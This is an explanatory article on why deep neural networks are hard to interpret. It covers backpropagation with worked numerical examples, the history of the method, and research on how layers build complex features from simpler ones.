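# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain: backpropagation and the features that layers learn

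## What would it mean to read a network's reasons?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or the details of a loan application, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Programmers choose the number and size of the layers, but the rules that separate a cat from a dog or a safe borrower from a risky one come from training. During training, an algorithm works through many examples and adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until the outputs are mostly right. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use networks of this kind.

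Engineers who have all of those numbers usually cannot say why the network labeled a particular photograph a cat. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity. Whether a given network is opaque depends on what would count as an explanation, which is easiest to see by comparing a network with systems whose reasons anyone can read.

### The parts of a network

The basic element of a network is the neuron, or unit, a small calculation that only loosely resembles a brain cell. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A weight sets how strongly one neuron's output affects another. A large positive weight raises the next neuron's sum, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight near zero barely changes it.

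Neurons sit side by side in layers, and a whole layer fits into one line:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of biases, and h is the list of activations passed to the next layer. The function f acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines the whole network as a chain of functions, each applied to the result of the one before. The number of functions in the chain is the network's depth, which gives "deep learning" its name.

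A network's last layer produces its output. Training data pair each input with the right output, so they give target values for the last layer but not for the layers between it and the input, which is why those are called hidden layers. The learning algorithm has to determine how to use the hidden layers, and it does so with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error.

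The things that hidden neurons learn to detect are called features. *Supervised Machine Learning*, another textbook chapter, treats hidden units as features that nobody observes directly but that help with prediction. Researchers use the word loosely. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, describes the usual working sense as a salient property of the input that the model represents, where changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. In what follows, a feature is a property of the input that the network detects and uses, whether one neuron represents it or a pattern across many neurons does.

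### Three conditions on a chain of reasons

Someone who is refused a loan will want to know why. A good answer is a series of steps that leads from the facts of the application to the refusal. The series is a chain of reasons if it meets three conditions. Each step must be intelligible, which means that it concerns something a person can recognise, such as income or a missed payment. The steps must be the ones that actually produced the output, which makes the explanation faithful. And there must be few enough steps for a person to follow.

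Researchers have proposed similar lists under other names. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated "decomposability", where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, from "simulatability", where a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, ask for fidelity, clarity and parsimony, and consider fidelity arguably the most important. Their fidelity is weaker than faithfulness because it requires only that the explanation match the network's output for each input. An explanation could do this in every case while describing a different computation from the one the network performs.

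The conditions also conflict with one another. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, observe that the most accurate descriptions of a network are hard for people to read, while the most readable ones often predict its behaviour poorly. They also repeat a warning that people who rate explanations tend to prefer simple ones, so researchers who rely on such ratings may end up building systems that are persuasive but not informative.

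### A loan tree and a medical expert system

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, and a small one meets all three conditions. The first question in a lender's tree might be whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years. If so, the lender refuses the loan. If not, the next question is whether debt repayments take more than 40 percent of the applicant's income. If they don't, the lender approves the loan. If they do, the lender approves it only if the applicant's income exceeds €60,000 a year.

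An applicant earns €42,000, spends 45 percent of it on debt repayments and has missed no payments. The program runs through its questions, gets the answers no, yes and no, and refuses the loan. The reasons are that repayments take up more than 40 percent of income and that the income is too low to make up for it. These reasons are the tests that the program ran, in words that the applicant understands. The applicant can also see from them that the loan would have been approved with repayments at 38 percent of income.

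Decision trees are not automatically readable. A full tree with 20 levels of questions has more than a million endings, though any one applicant answers only 20 of the questions. Lipton pointed out this gap between the size of a tree and the length of one path, which means that a single decision can be readable even when the whole tree is not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its trees for this reason. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules. Each may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the decision in their head. Lipton went further and suggested that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

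Expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supply, could print their reasons on a larger scale. The best known is MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, its explanations grew out of a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team saw that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In a 1973 essay, Gorry, from a group at M.I.T. working on kidney disease, argued that a program should also show the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them, so that an expert could correct any that were wrong.

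*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation that shows how far MYCIN could explain its reasoning. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed Rule 037. Earlier steps had established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection had also been caught outside the hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up Rule 003, which used that family to narrow down the organism's identity. The doctor could also type HOW to see where the earlier facts came from. MYCIN had used Rule 027 to reach the finding about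 oxygen, and the doctor had supplied the gram stain result in answer to question 11.

The printout was faithful because MYCIN recorded its steps and produced the English text from the same rules it executed. The record, called the history tree, listed every goal the program pursued and every rule it tried, along with whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why. Every rule used a vocabulary of 60 primitives, and the software translated each primitive by filling in a template.

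Clancey describes a limit of MYCIN's explanations in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, which he found when adapting the rules to teach medical students. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rules didn't include this. MYCIN could therefore show that it had used the rule, but not why the rule was sound. A chain of reasons, in the sense used here, requires only showing that a rule was used. Even that is more than people reliably provide. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors very often could not, and Lipton remarks that humans have none of the kinds of transparency he lists.

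### The same loan in a small network

Suppose the lender replaces the tree with a network trained on its past decisions. The network has three inputs: income in units of €100,000, debt repayments as a fraction of income, and the number of missed payments. These feed three hidden neurons with ReLU functions, which feed one output neuron with a bias of −0.4. A positive output means approval. The weights are invented, but those of a real trained network would look much the same.

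| Hidden neuron | Weight on income | Weight on debt | Weight on missed payments | Bias | Activation for the applicant | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | −2.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.301 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.187 | −1.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.3 |

The inputs for the applicant from before are 0.42, 0.45 and 0. Neuron A computes 1.3 × 0.42 − 2.1 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.7, which is 0.301. The other two neurons compute 0.187 and 0.847 in the same way. The output neuron then computes 1.2 × 0.301 − 1.9 × 0.187 + 0.3 × 0.847 − 0.4, which is about −0.14, so the network rejects the loan application, as the tree did.

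This account is complete, since sixteen numbers define the network and the short calculation is exactly what produced the refusal. But its middle steps are not intelligible. Neuron C responds to high income combined with heavy debt, and missed payments reduce its response. Loan officers have no word for that quantity, and nothing in the training required the network to use quantities they could name.

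At this size a patient reader can get around the hidden neurons. All three activations are positive for this applicant, so the ReLU functions change nothing and the two layers collapse into a single sum:

score = 0.85 + 3.45 × income − 5.42 × debt − 2.71 × missed payments

Debt is the only item that counts against this applicant, and repayments below about 42 percent of income would have led to approval. But the formula holds only while the same neurons stay on. If the income rises to €80,000 with the same debt, neuron B drops to zero and the weight on debt falls from 5.42 to 2.19. Three hidden neurons allow at most eight on-off patterns, each with its own formula. A layer of a hundred neurons with a hundred inputs allows up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30.

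### Why opacity is not secrecy

A court can order a company to disclose a secret scoring method, but a neural network remains opaque even after full disclosure. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect all the weights and carry out the calculations. But we lack a translation of those calculations into the terms of the subject, whether credit or cancer. Gilpin and colleagues likewise note that printing all of a network's parameters and operations would always give a perfectly complete explanation of it. Their example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 300 years to check one classification, and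 would end up with a very long list of true statements about unlabelled numbers.

European law now rejects such a list as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment by the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, states that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that merely communicating an algorithm is not enough. In the full judgment, the court also rejected a detailed description of every step, because neither that nor the algorithm would be concise and intelligible enough. These requirements are close to the three conditions above. The case also shows why faithfulness is one of them, since the information the customer received indicated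 very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The customer needed an explanation of one output, but an engineer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how the model behaves in general, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the other. The sum above explains one refusal and would mislead anyone who applied it to the richer applicant. Similarly, Ras and colleagues find that among rules extracted from networks, those for one input or its close neighbours are more faithful than those meant to cover every input.

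A network can be opaque in two senses. It is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. Because inference opacity concerns how inputs lead to outputs in general, explaining a single refusal does not reduce it.

The lender's small network has only one of these properties. An analyst could write down the formula for each of its patterns by hand in an afternoon, and together the formulas would account for every possible applicant. On one view, only size separates this network from those that people can't understand by inspection. But neuron B's weight of 1.7 on debt doesn't show which past loans moved it to that value, or whether it would have ended up different if the same loans had come in another order. If a standard method had produced the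 lender's tree from the same records, an analyst could recompute its 40 percent threshold from them and get the same answer each time.

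## How does backpropagation set the weights of hidden layers?

The lender's records show which past applicants got a loan, but not what neurons A, B and C should compute. If the network scores an applicant too low, any of its sixteen numbers could be at fault, and the records don't show which ones to change. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to an error in the overall result.

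In a network without hidden neurons, every weight leads straight to an output with a known target, and by 1960 researchers had simple rules for adjusting such weights. But these networks can't learn some very simple tasks. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives the example of "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single weighted sum of the two inputs can separate those cases from the others. Adding one hidden neuron that detects when both inputs are 1 solves the problem, but a person or a learning rule has to set that neuron's weights.

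Frank Rosenblatt, who built early networks called perceptrons, could train a neuron only if he knew its desired output. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, he usually wired the hidden layer at random, kept it fixed and trained only the output layer. He also tried to send errors back to the hidden neurons, using improvised rules. Bernard Widrow, another pioneer, recalled that his group never found a way to train both layers at once.

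The difficulty arose partly because these researchers used neurons whose output jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A small change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, so they couldn't tell whether the change had helped. If the output instead varies gradually with the weights, its slope with respect to each weight shows which way to adjust that weight.

### From the loss to every weight

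Training needs one number for how wrong the network is, the loss. For a single output y and its target t, a common choice is half the squared error:

L = ½(y − t)²

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight. A positive slope means that raising the weight would raise the loss, so the weight should go down. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once by this rule:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

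The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, the training program adds up or averages the slopes over a group of examples before changing the weights.

Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss for every weight with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes would take a million and one runs for a single step in a network with a million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that calculating a gradient by backpropagation takes only a small multiple of the work of calculating the function, however many variables there are. He quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who put the usual ratio at about 1.5.

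Backpropagation saves computation by using the chain rule of calculus. If a affects b and b affects c, the slope of c with respect to a is the product of the two slopes. If a affects c along several routes, the products for the routes are added. A weight in an early layer can affect the loss only through its own neuron, and that neuron only through the neurons it feeds. The algorithm starts at the output and works backward, so it can calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each neuron's output once and reuse it for everything further back.

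Let zⱼ be neuron j's weighted sum, before the nonlinear function f turns it into the activation hⱼ. The neuron's error signal, δⱼ, is the slope of the loss with respect to zⱼ. For an output neuron that passes on its sum unchanged, the error signal is just y − t. For a hidden neuron, it comes from the error signals of the neurons in the next layer:

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × (w₁ⱼδ₁ + w₂ⱼδ₂ + …)

Here wₖⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k of the next layer, and f′ is the slope of f. With ReLU, f′ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The slope for any weight into neuron j is δⱼ times the activation, or the input, that arrives through that weight.

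Backpropagation assigns credit recursively. Hidden neurons have no targets, so it computes each one's error signal from the error signals in the next layer toward the output and the weights connecting the neuron to that layer.

### One step in numbers

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output that sums its weighted inputs, and no biases. The inputs are 1 and 0.5, and the target is 1. The weights into neuron 1 are 0.5 and 0.4, and those into neuron 2 are −0.2 and 0.8. The output weights are 1 and −0.5.

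On the forward pass, neuron 1 computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, and neuron 2 computes −0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The output is 1 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so the loss is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08.

On the backward pass, the output's error signal is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Both hidden neurons are on, so f′ is 1 for each. Neuron 1's error signal is 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4, and neuron 2's is −0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2. Multiplying each error signal by what came in through each weight gives the six slopes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows:

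| Weight | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to neuron 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.54 |
| Input 2 to neuron 1 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Input 1 to neuron 2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Input 2 to neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Neuron 1 to output | 1 | −0.28 | 1.028 |
| Neuron 2 to output | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.492 |

With the same inputs, the hidden neurons now compute 0.75 and 0.175. The output rises to about 0.685, and the loss falls to about 0.050. This fall of 0.030 is slightly smaller than the 0.033 predicted from the slopes alone. The slopes are exact only at the starting point and change as the weights change, so the steps have to be small.

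### What an error signal contains

Both weights into neuron 2 went down, although the output was too low. The only reason is that neuron 2 happened to have a negative outgoing weight, so less activity there meant a higher output. Had that weight been 0.5 instead of −0.5, the output would have been 0.8, neuron 2's error signal would have been −0.1, and the same inputs and target would have raised both of its incoming weights.

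Neuron 2's update also depends on neuron 1's output. If neuron 1 had produced 1.1 instead of 0.7, the network's output would have been exactly right and neuron 2 would not have changed. If neuron 1 had produced 1.3, the network's output would have been too high, and the update would have raised neuron 2's output. Each neuron's update is based on the current outputs of the other neurons, even though those neurons change in the same step.

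The first weight into neuron 2 went from −0.2 to −0.22 because the input was 1, the output was 0.4 too low, the outgoing weight was −0.5 and the learning rate was 0.1. This explanation is complete and accurate, but it would be the same whether the inputs described loans or photographs. The error signal has only a direction and a size, and it doesn't indicate what the neuron detects or should detect.

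Duede and Davey (2024) describe the same contrast for whole networks in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. In their view, the trained network is opaque, but the training procedure is transparent because its rules are known and anyone can see how the code carries them out. Students in a first machine learning course often write their own version of backpropagation.

Over thousands of examples, weight changes that lower the loss for one applicant but raise it for another tend to cancel out, while changes that lower the loss for many applicants add up. In this way, regularities in the data can shape a hidden neuron without anyone having described them.

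### Interchangeable neurons

If the two hidden neurons had started with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weight, they would have received the same error signals, changed in the same way and stayed identical throughout training. The network would in effect have had one hidden neuron. Rumelhart and colleagues call this the symmetry problem and avoid it by starting with small random weights. These initial differences help determine what each neuron ends up computing.

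A neuron's job is also not tied to its position in the layer. If the two neurons in the example swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same for every input. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) notes that the training loss also stays the same when any two neurons in a fully connected hidden layer swap places. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 2 for two neurons, 3,628,800 for ten and about 10^158 for a hundred. In a network with several hidden layers, these counts multiply, as *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth* (2018) sets out in a bound on how many different functions a network can compute.

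The interchangeability of neurons within a hidden layer makes a network only modestly harder to interpret. A neuron that detects heavy debt does so in any position, so an analyst who finds it can label it. But the analyst can't assume that the label fits the neuron in the same position in another network trained on the same data, or compare the two networks weight by weight.

The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. In the worked example, neuron 1 could have had incoming weights of 1.0 and 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the output would still have been 0.6. But the same training step would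 then have raised the output to about 0.706 instead of 0.685, so two networks that compute the same function can learn differently from the same example.

Training targets constrain only the output, so hidden neurons can do different jobs in networks that give the same answers. For exclusive or, Rumelhart and colleagues first drew a network by hand, with a hidden neuron that turns on when both inputs are on. After 558 passes through the four possible inputs, backpropagation produced a network that also gives the right answers, but its hidden neuron turns on when neither input is on.

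Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three authors, nearly abandoned backpropagation over a case like this. He had set a network the task of passing eight different signals through three hidden neurons, and he expected each signal to get its own code of zeros and ones. As *backstory of backpropagation* recounts from an interview, he didn't find that structure in the weights and concluded that the method was not much good. Then he checked the error, which was zero. In the 1986 chapter's solution to the same kind of task, four of the eight codes use the value 0.5.

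### From rounding errors to family trees

Backpropagation began outside neural network research. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the backward calculation in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to estimate how small rounding errors add up over a long computation, which requires the slope of the final result with respect to every intermediate one. The thesis did not refer to neural networks, according to *Who invented backpropagation?*. Griewank reports that Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976. Griewank also credits Ostrowski with applying the technique to models of chemical processes in the 1960s.

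Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation in the early 1970s as a doctoral student at Harvard, while trying to express Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy in mathematics. His committee wanted a more respectable application. In his 1974 thesis, he used the method to fit a model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation. He struggled to publish the method itself until about 1982.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 without knowing about the earlier work. Hinton first objected that it would fail because it couldn't break symmetry, the problem that random starting weights solve. He then objected that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights where every small change increases the loss even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and his colleagues found that this rarely happened in the tasks they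 tried. They trained networks on the exclusive-or (XOR) problem hundreds of times, and only two got stuck.

The method became widely known through a 1986 *Nature* paper by the same three authors, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Backpropagation is still the core method for optimizing today's large models, although developers have changed the architectures and added further stages of training, as the LessWrong post *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution* points out.

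One experiment in the *Nature* paper shows what hidden neurons can learn to detect. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes it most fully. Hinton drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same structure. Together they contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". He trained the network to take a person and a relationship as input and output the person or people who completed the fact.

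Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs did not show that two people had anything in common. Six hidden neurons received input from the person units, and six others received input from the relationship units. A central layer of twelve neurons combined the outputs of both groups and fed a layer of six, which led to the 24 output units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times.

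He then examined the six neurons that received the person's identity. Neuron 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Neuron 2 encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and neuron 6 encoded the branch of the family. Neither generation nor branch appeared in the inputs or targets. The network learned to represent them because they help predict the answers. For example, knowing Colin's generation narrows down who his aunt might be. Most of the other neurons ignored nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian had similar patterns of activity, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

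None of the six neurons encoded the person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. This is probably because words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. A human describing the people in a family would be unlikely to leave it out, but the neurons learned to detect features that lowered the loss on this particular set of questions.

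The network also did well on the four facts that Hinton had held back, getting all four right in one training run and three right in another that started from different random weights. This is a very small test, but matching people with the answers they had appeared with in training would have done badly, because none of the four people had appeared with the correct answer.

These results show that backpropagation can produce hidden neurons that people can interpret, though Hinton made this easier by shrinking all the weights by 0.2 percent after every update. This procedure, called weight decay, kept only the useful weights large. Without it, the network would have reached negligible error after 573 passes instead of 1,500. Weight decay can also make neurons harder to interpret, because it sometimes splits one function between two neurons, each with weights half the size. Hinton suggested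 simply listing the people for whom a neuron is active, instead of claiming that its activity means "old".

The numbers 1, 2 and 6 are arbitrary, because the hidden neurons in this small network can be ordered in about 1.8 × 10^17 equivalent ways. The labels were possible because each of the 24 weights into a neuron came from an input that stood for one named person. The twelve neurons in the central layer get their inputs from other hidden neurons, so their weights can't be matched with names in the same way.

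## How do layers come to build complex features from simple ones?

Two hidden neurons are enough to solve exclusive or, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, and the solution is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
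| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron, h₁, counts the inputs that are on, and the second, h₂, is active only when both are. Neither is enough on its own to tell whether exactly one input is on, because no threshold on h₁ separates a count of 1 from both 0 and 2, and h₂ is 0 whether one input is on or none. The output neuron subtracts twice h₂ from h₁, which reduces the count of 2 to 0 when both inputs are on.

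The hidden layer transforms the input so that a single weighted sum can solve the task. A deep network repeats this step many times, so each layer only has to compute features that a weighted sum and a simple nonlinearity can produce from the previous layer's output.

### Edges, textures and dog heads

The best-known examples of layered features come from convolutional networks, which classify images. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. A grid of neurons, called a feature map, shares one set of weights, so it detects the same feature at every position in the image.

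Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network of this kind on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For each feature map, they took the nine strongest activations and ran the network's operations roughly in reverse, from each activation down to the pixels, to see what in the image had caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colors. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

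They also covered parts of each photograph with a gray square. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability the network assigned to "Pomeranian" fell sharply. If a ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

These pictures show what activates a neuron, but not how the layers below produce the response. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for the mechanism in the weights of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. One of its early layers contains neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. The weights connecting a simpler curve detector in the previous layer to one of these neurons form a 5-by-5 grid, and the positive weights trace the curve. The later neuron is therefore active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The weights from simpler detectors for the opposite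 orientation are negative.

*Zoom In* describes similar constructions in later layers. A car detector has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom. For dog heads, the network has two mirror-image pathways through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons combine them to respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues had thought the network might use a cruder method, with a neuron responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

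In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers tested the scheme they had found for curve detectors by building an artificial network and setting its weights by hand to follow that scheme. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained ones did.

Some features were unexpected, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. This helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also reported parts they could not explain. They didn't understand the role of the many weaker connections that accompany the main ones, and some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They found curve detectors in four architectures, but said they had only anecdotal evidence that networks in general learn the same features.

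Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Some of these patterns detected curves in orientations that no single neuron detected. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each orientation, plus a leftover pattern that responded to both and shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer patterns at once. Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey. They fit the account of curves built from simpler curves, but suggest that the building blocks are sometimes patterns across neurons.

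Language models also learn simple things before complex ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how training unfolds, cites evidence that early in training they form a "bigram subnetwork", a part that predicts the next word from the current word alone. This finding is about the order of learning and does not establish that later layers build their features from those of earlier layers, as the car detector does with wheels and windows.

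### Why strong distinctions come first

Backpropagation does not specify a hierarchy of features, so any hierarchy that forms must come from the data and from how the layers change together during training.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied this in networks simple enough to solve exactly. They removed the nonlinear functions, so the networks could compute only weighted sums but still learned in a complicated way. One network learned the properties of four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. The two animals can move, and each item has a property of its own, such as flying or having bark. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks the associations between items and properties into separate distinctions: animal or plant, bird or fish, and flower or tree. Each distinction has a strength s,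 which is larger when the distinction accounts for more of the training data. The animal-plant distinction is stronger than the two finer ones.

Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a distinction so far. With one hidden layer and small random starting weights, their solution implies that a grows at this rate:

rate of growth = 2a(s − a)/τ

Here τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor a appears because the slope for a weight in one layer contains the weights of the other layer, as in the worked example of backpropagation. While the weights are small, learning is slow in both layers, and stronger distinctions pull ahead exponentially. The time needed to get from a tiny strength ε to within ε of the final value is

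t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, a distinction of strength 4 takes about 2.1τ to learn and one of strength 2 takes about 3.8τ. In a network without a hidden layer, the time is τ × ln(s/ε), which gives 8.3τ and 7.6τ, so the network learns both at nearly the same time.

The network with a hidden layer therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish. In between, it makes an error that a network without a hidden layer never makes. Its estimate that a salmon can fly rises, because a salmon is an animal and one of the two animals flies, then falls once the network has learned to tell birds from fish.

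The solution determines the order of learning but not what each hidden neuron does. Saxe and colleagues show that it determines the hidden activity only up to an arbitrary rotation. Two networks could therefore produce identical outputs even if one represents the animal-plant distinction in a single hidden neuron and the other spreads it across all of them.

Nonlinear networks learn in a similar order. According to *Position*, they first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complex statistics. The paper also questions whether simplicity causes this order, since networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and the frequent patterns in nature may happen to be simple. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes loss curves that alternate between long plateaus and sharp drops as the network's function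 becomes more complex. Mathematicians have proved this for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but not for the whole training of deeper networks.

The order in which a network learns distinctions also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of an optimizer called Muon. Linear networks trained with the spectral method learn strong and weak distinctions at the same time.

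### How many examples a hierarchy needs

The mathematics of linear networks can explain the order in which features are learned, but not how layers build complex features from simple ones, because a linear network cannot build new features out of old ones. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this process with an artificial task called the random hierarchy model. In this model, each class can produce any of m groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can in turn produce any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the lowest level, a string of s^L symbols, and has to identify the class. Groups that come from the same higher-level feature are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the class.

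Suppose there are ten classes, ten synonyms for every feature, groups of two, and three levels. The strings are then eight symbols long, and there are 100 million of them. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

(number of classes) × m^L

training examples, which here comes to 10,000. Networks with a single hidden layer, which they tested on two-level tasks, learned only after training on a sizable share of all possible strings.

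Deep networks need so few examples because synonyms, which are pairs of symbols that come from the same higher-level feature, have the same statistical relationship to the class. Two synonyms occur more often with the same classes, so the error signals push the weights for both in the same direction. Once a layer responds to both pairs in the same way, it has in effect replaced each pair with one symbol, and the next layer receives a string half as long.

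Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the second layer's activity changed. The layer became insensitive to the swaps at the same number of training examples at which the test error dropped. They also trained deep networks in a way that barely changes the hidden features, and these networks failed even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

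*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks from roughly m^L examples, even when trained one layer at a time. The network has the right group size built in. It remains a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more examples. The proof requires that the label be correlated with the low-level parts, that this signal be clean enough to keep a lower layer from fitting what higher layers should learn, and that the lower-level features be at least roughly recoverable.

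Their result also shows a limit on interpreting such a network. The researchers know the rules that generated the data here because they wrote them, but Ren and colleagues point out that inputs and labels alone do not in general determine those rules. The layers learn substitutes that are good enough for the next layer to use.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, give a more general recipe for how a layer could select features. If z is the list of activations from the previous layer and y is the label, the layer calculates the table

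C = average of y × zzᵀ

over the training examples. The entry for two activations shows how their product varies with the label. The layer keeps the combinations of activations that are most strongly related to the label in this sense (the leading eigenvectors of C), passes random mixtures of them through a nonlinear function, and hands the result to the next layer.

Exclusive or shows how this works. Each input is coded as −1 or 1, and the label is 1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they agree. Neither input alone is correlated with the label, but their product is always the negative of the label, so C has zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. The square of the sum is 4 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so it determines the label. Both hidden neurons at the start of this section also begin by adding the two inputs.

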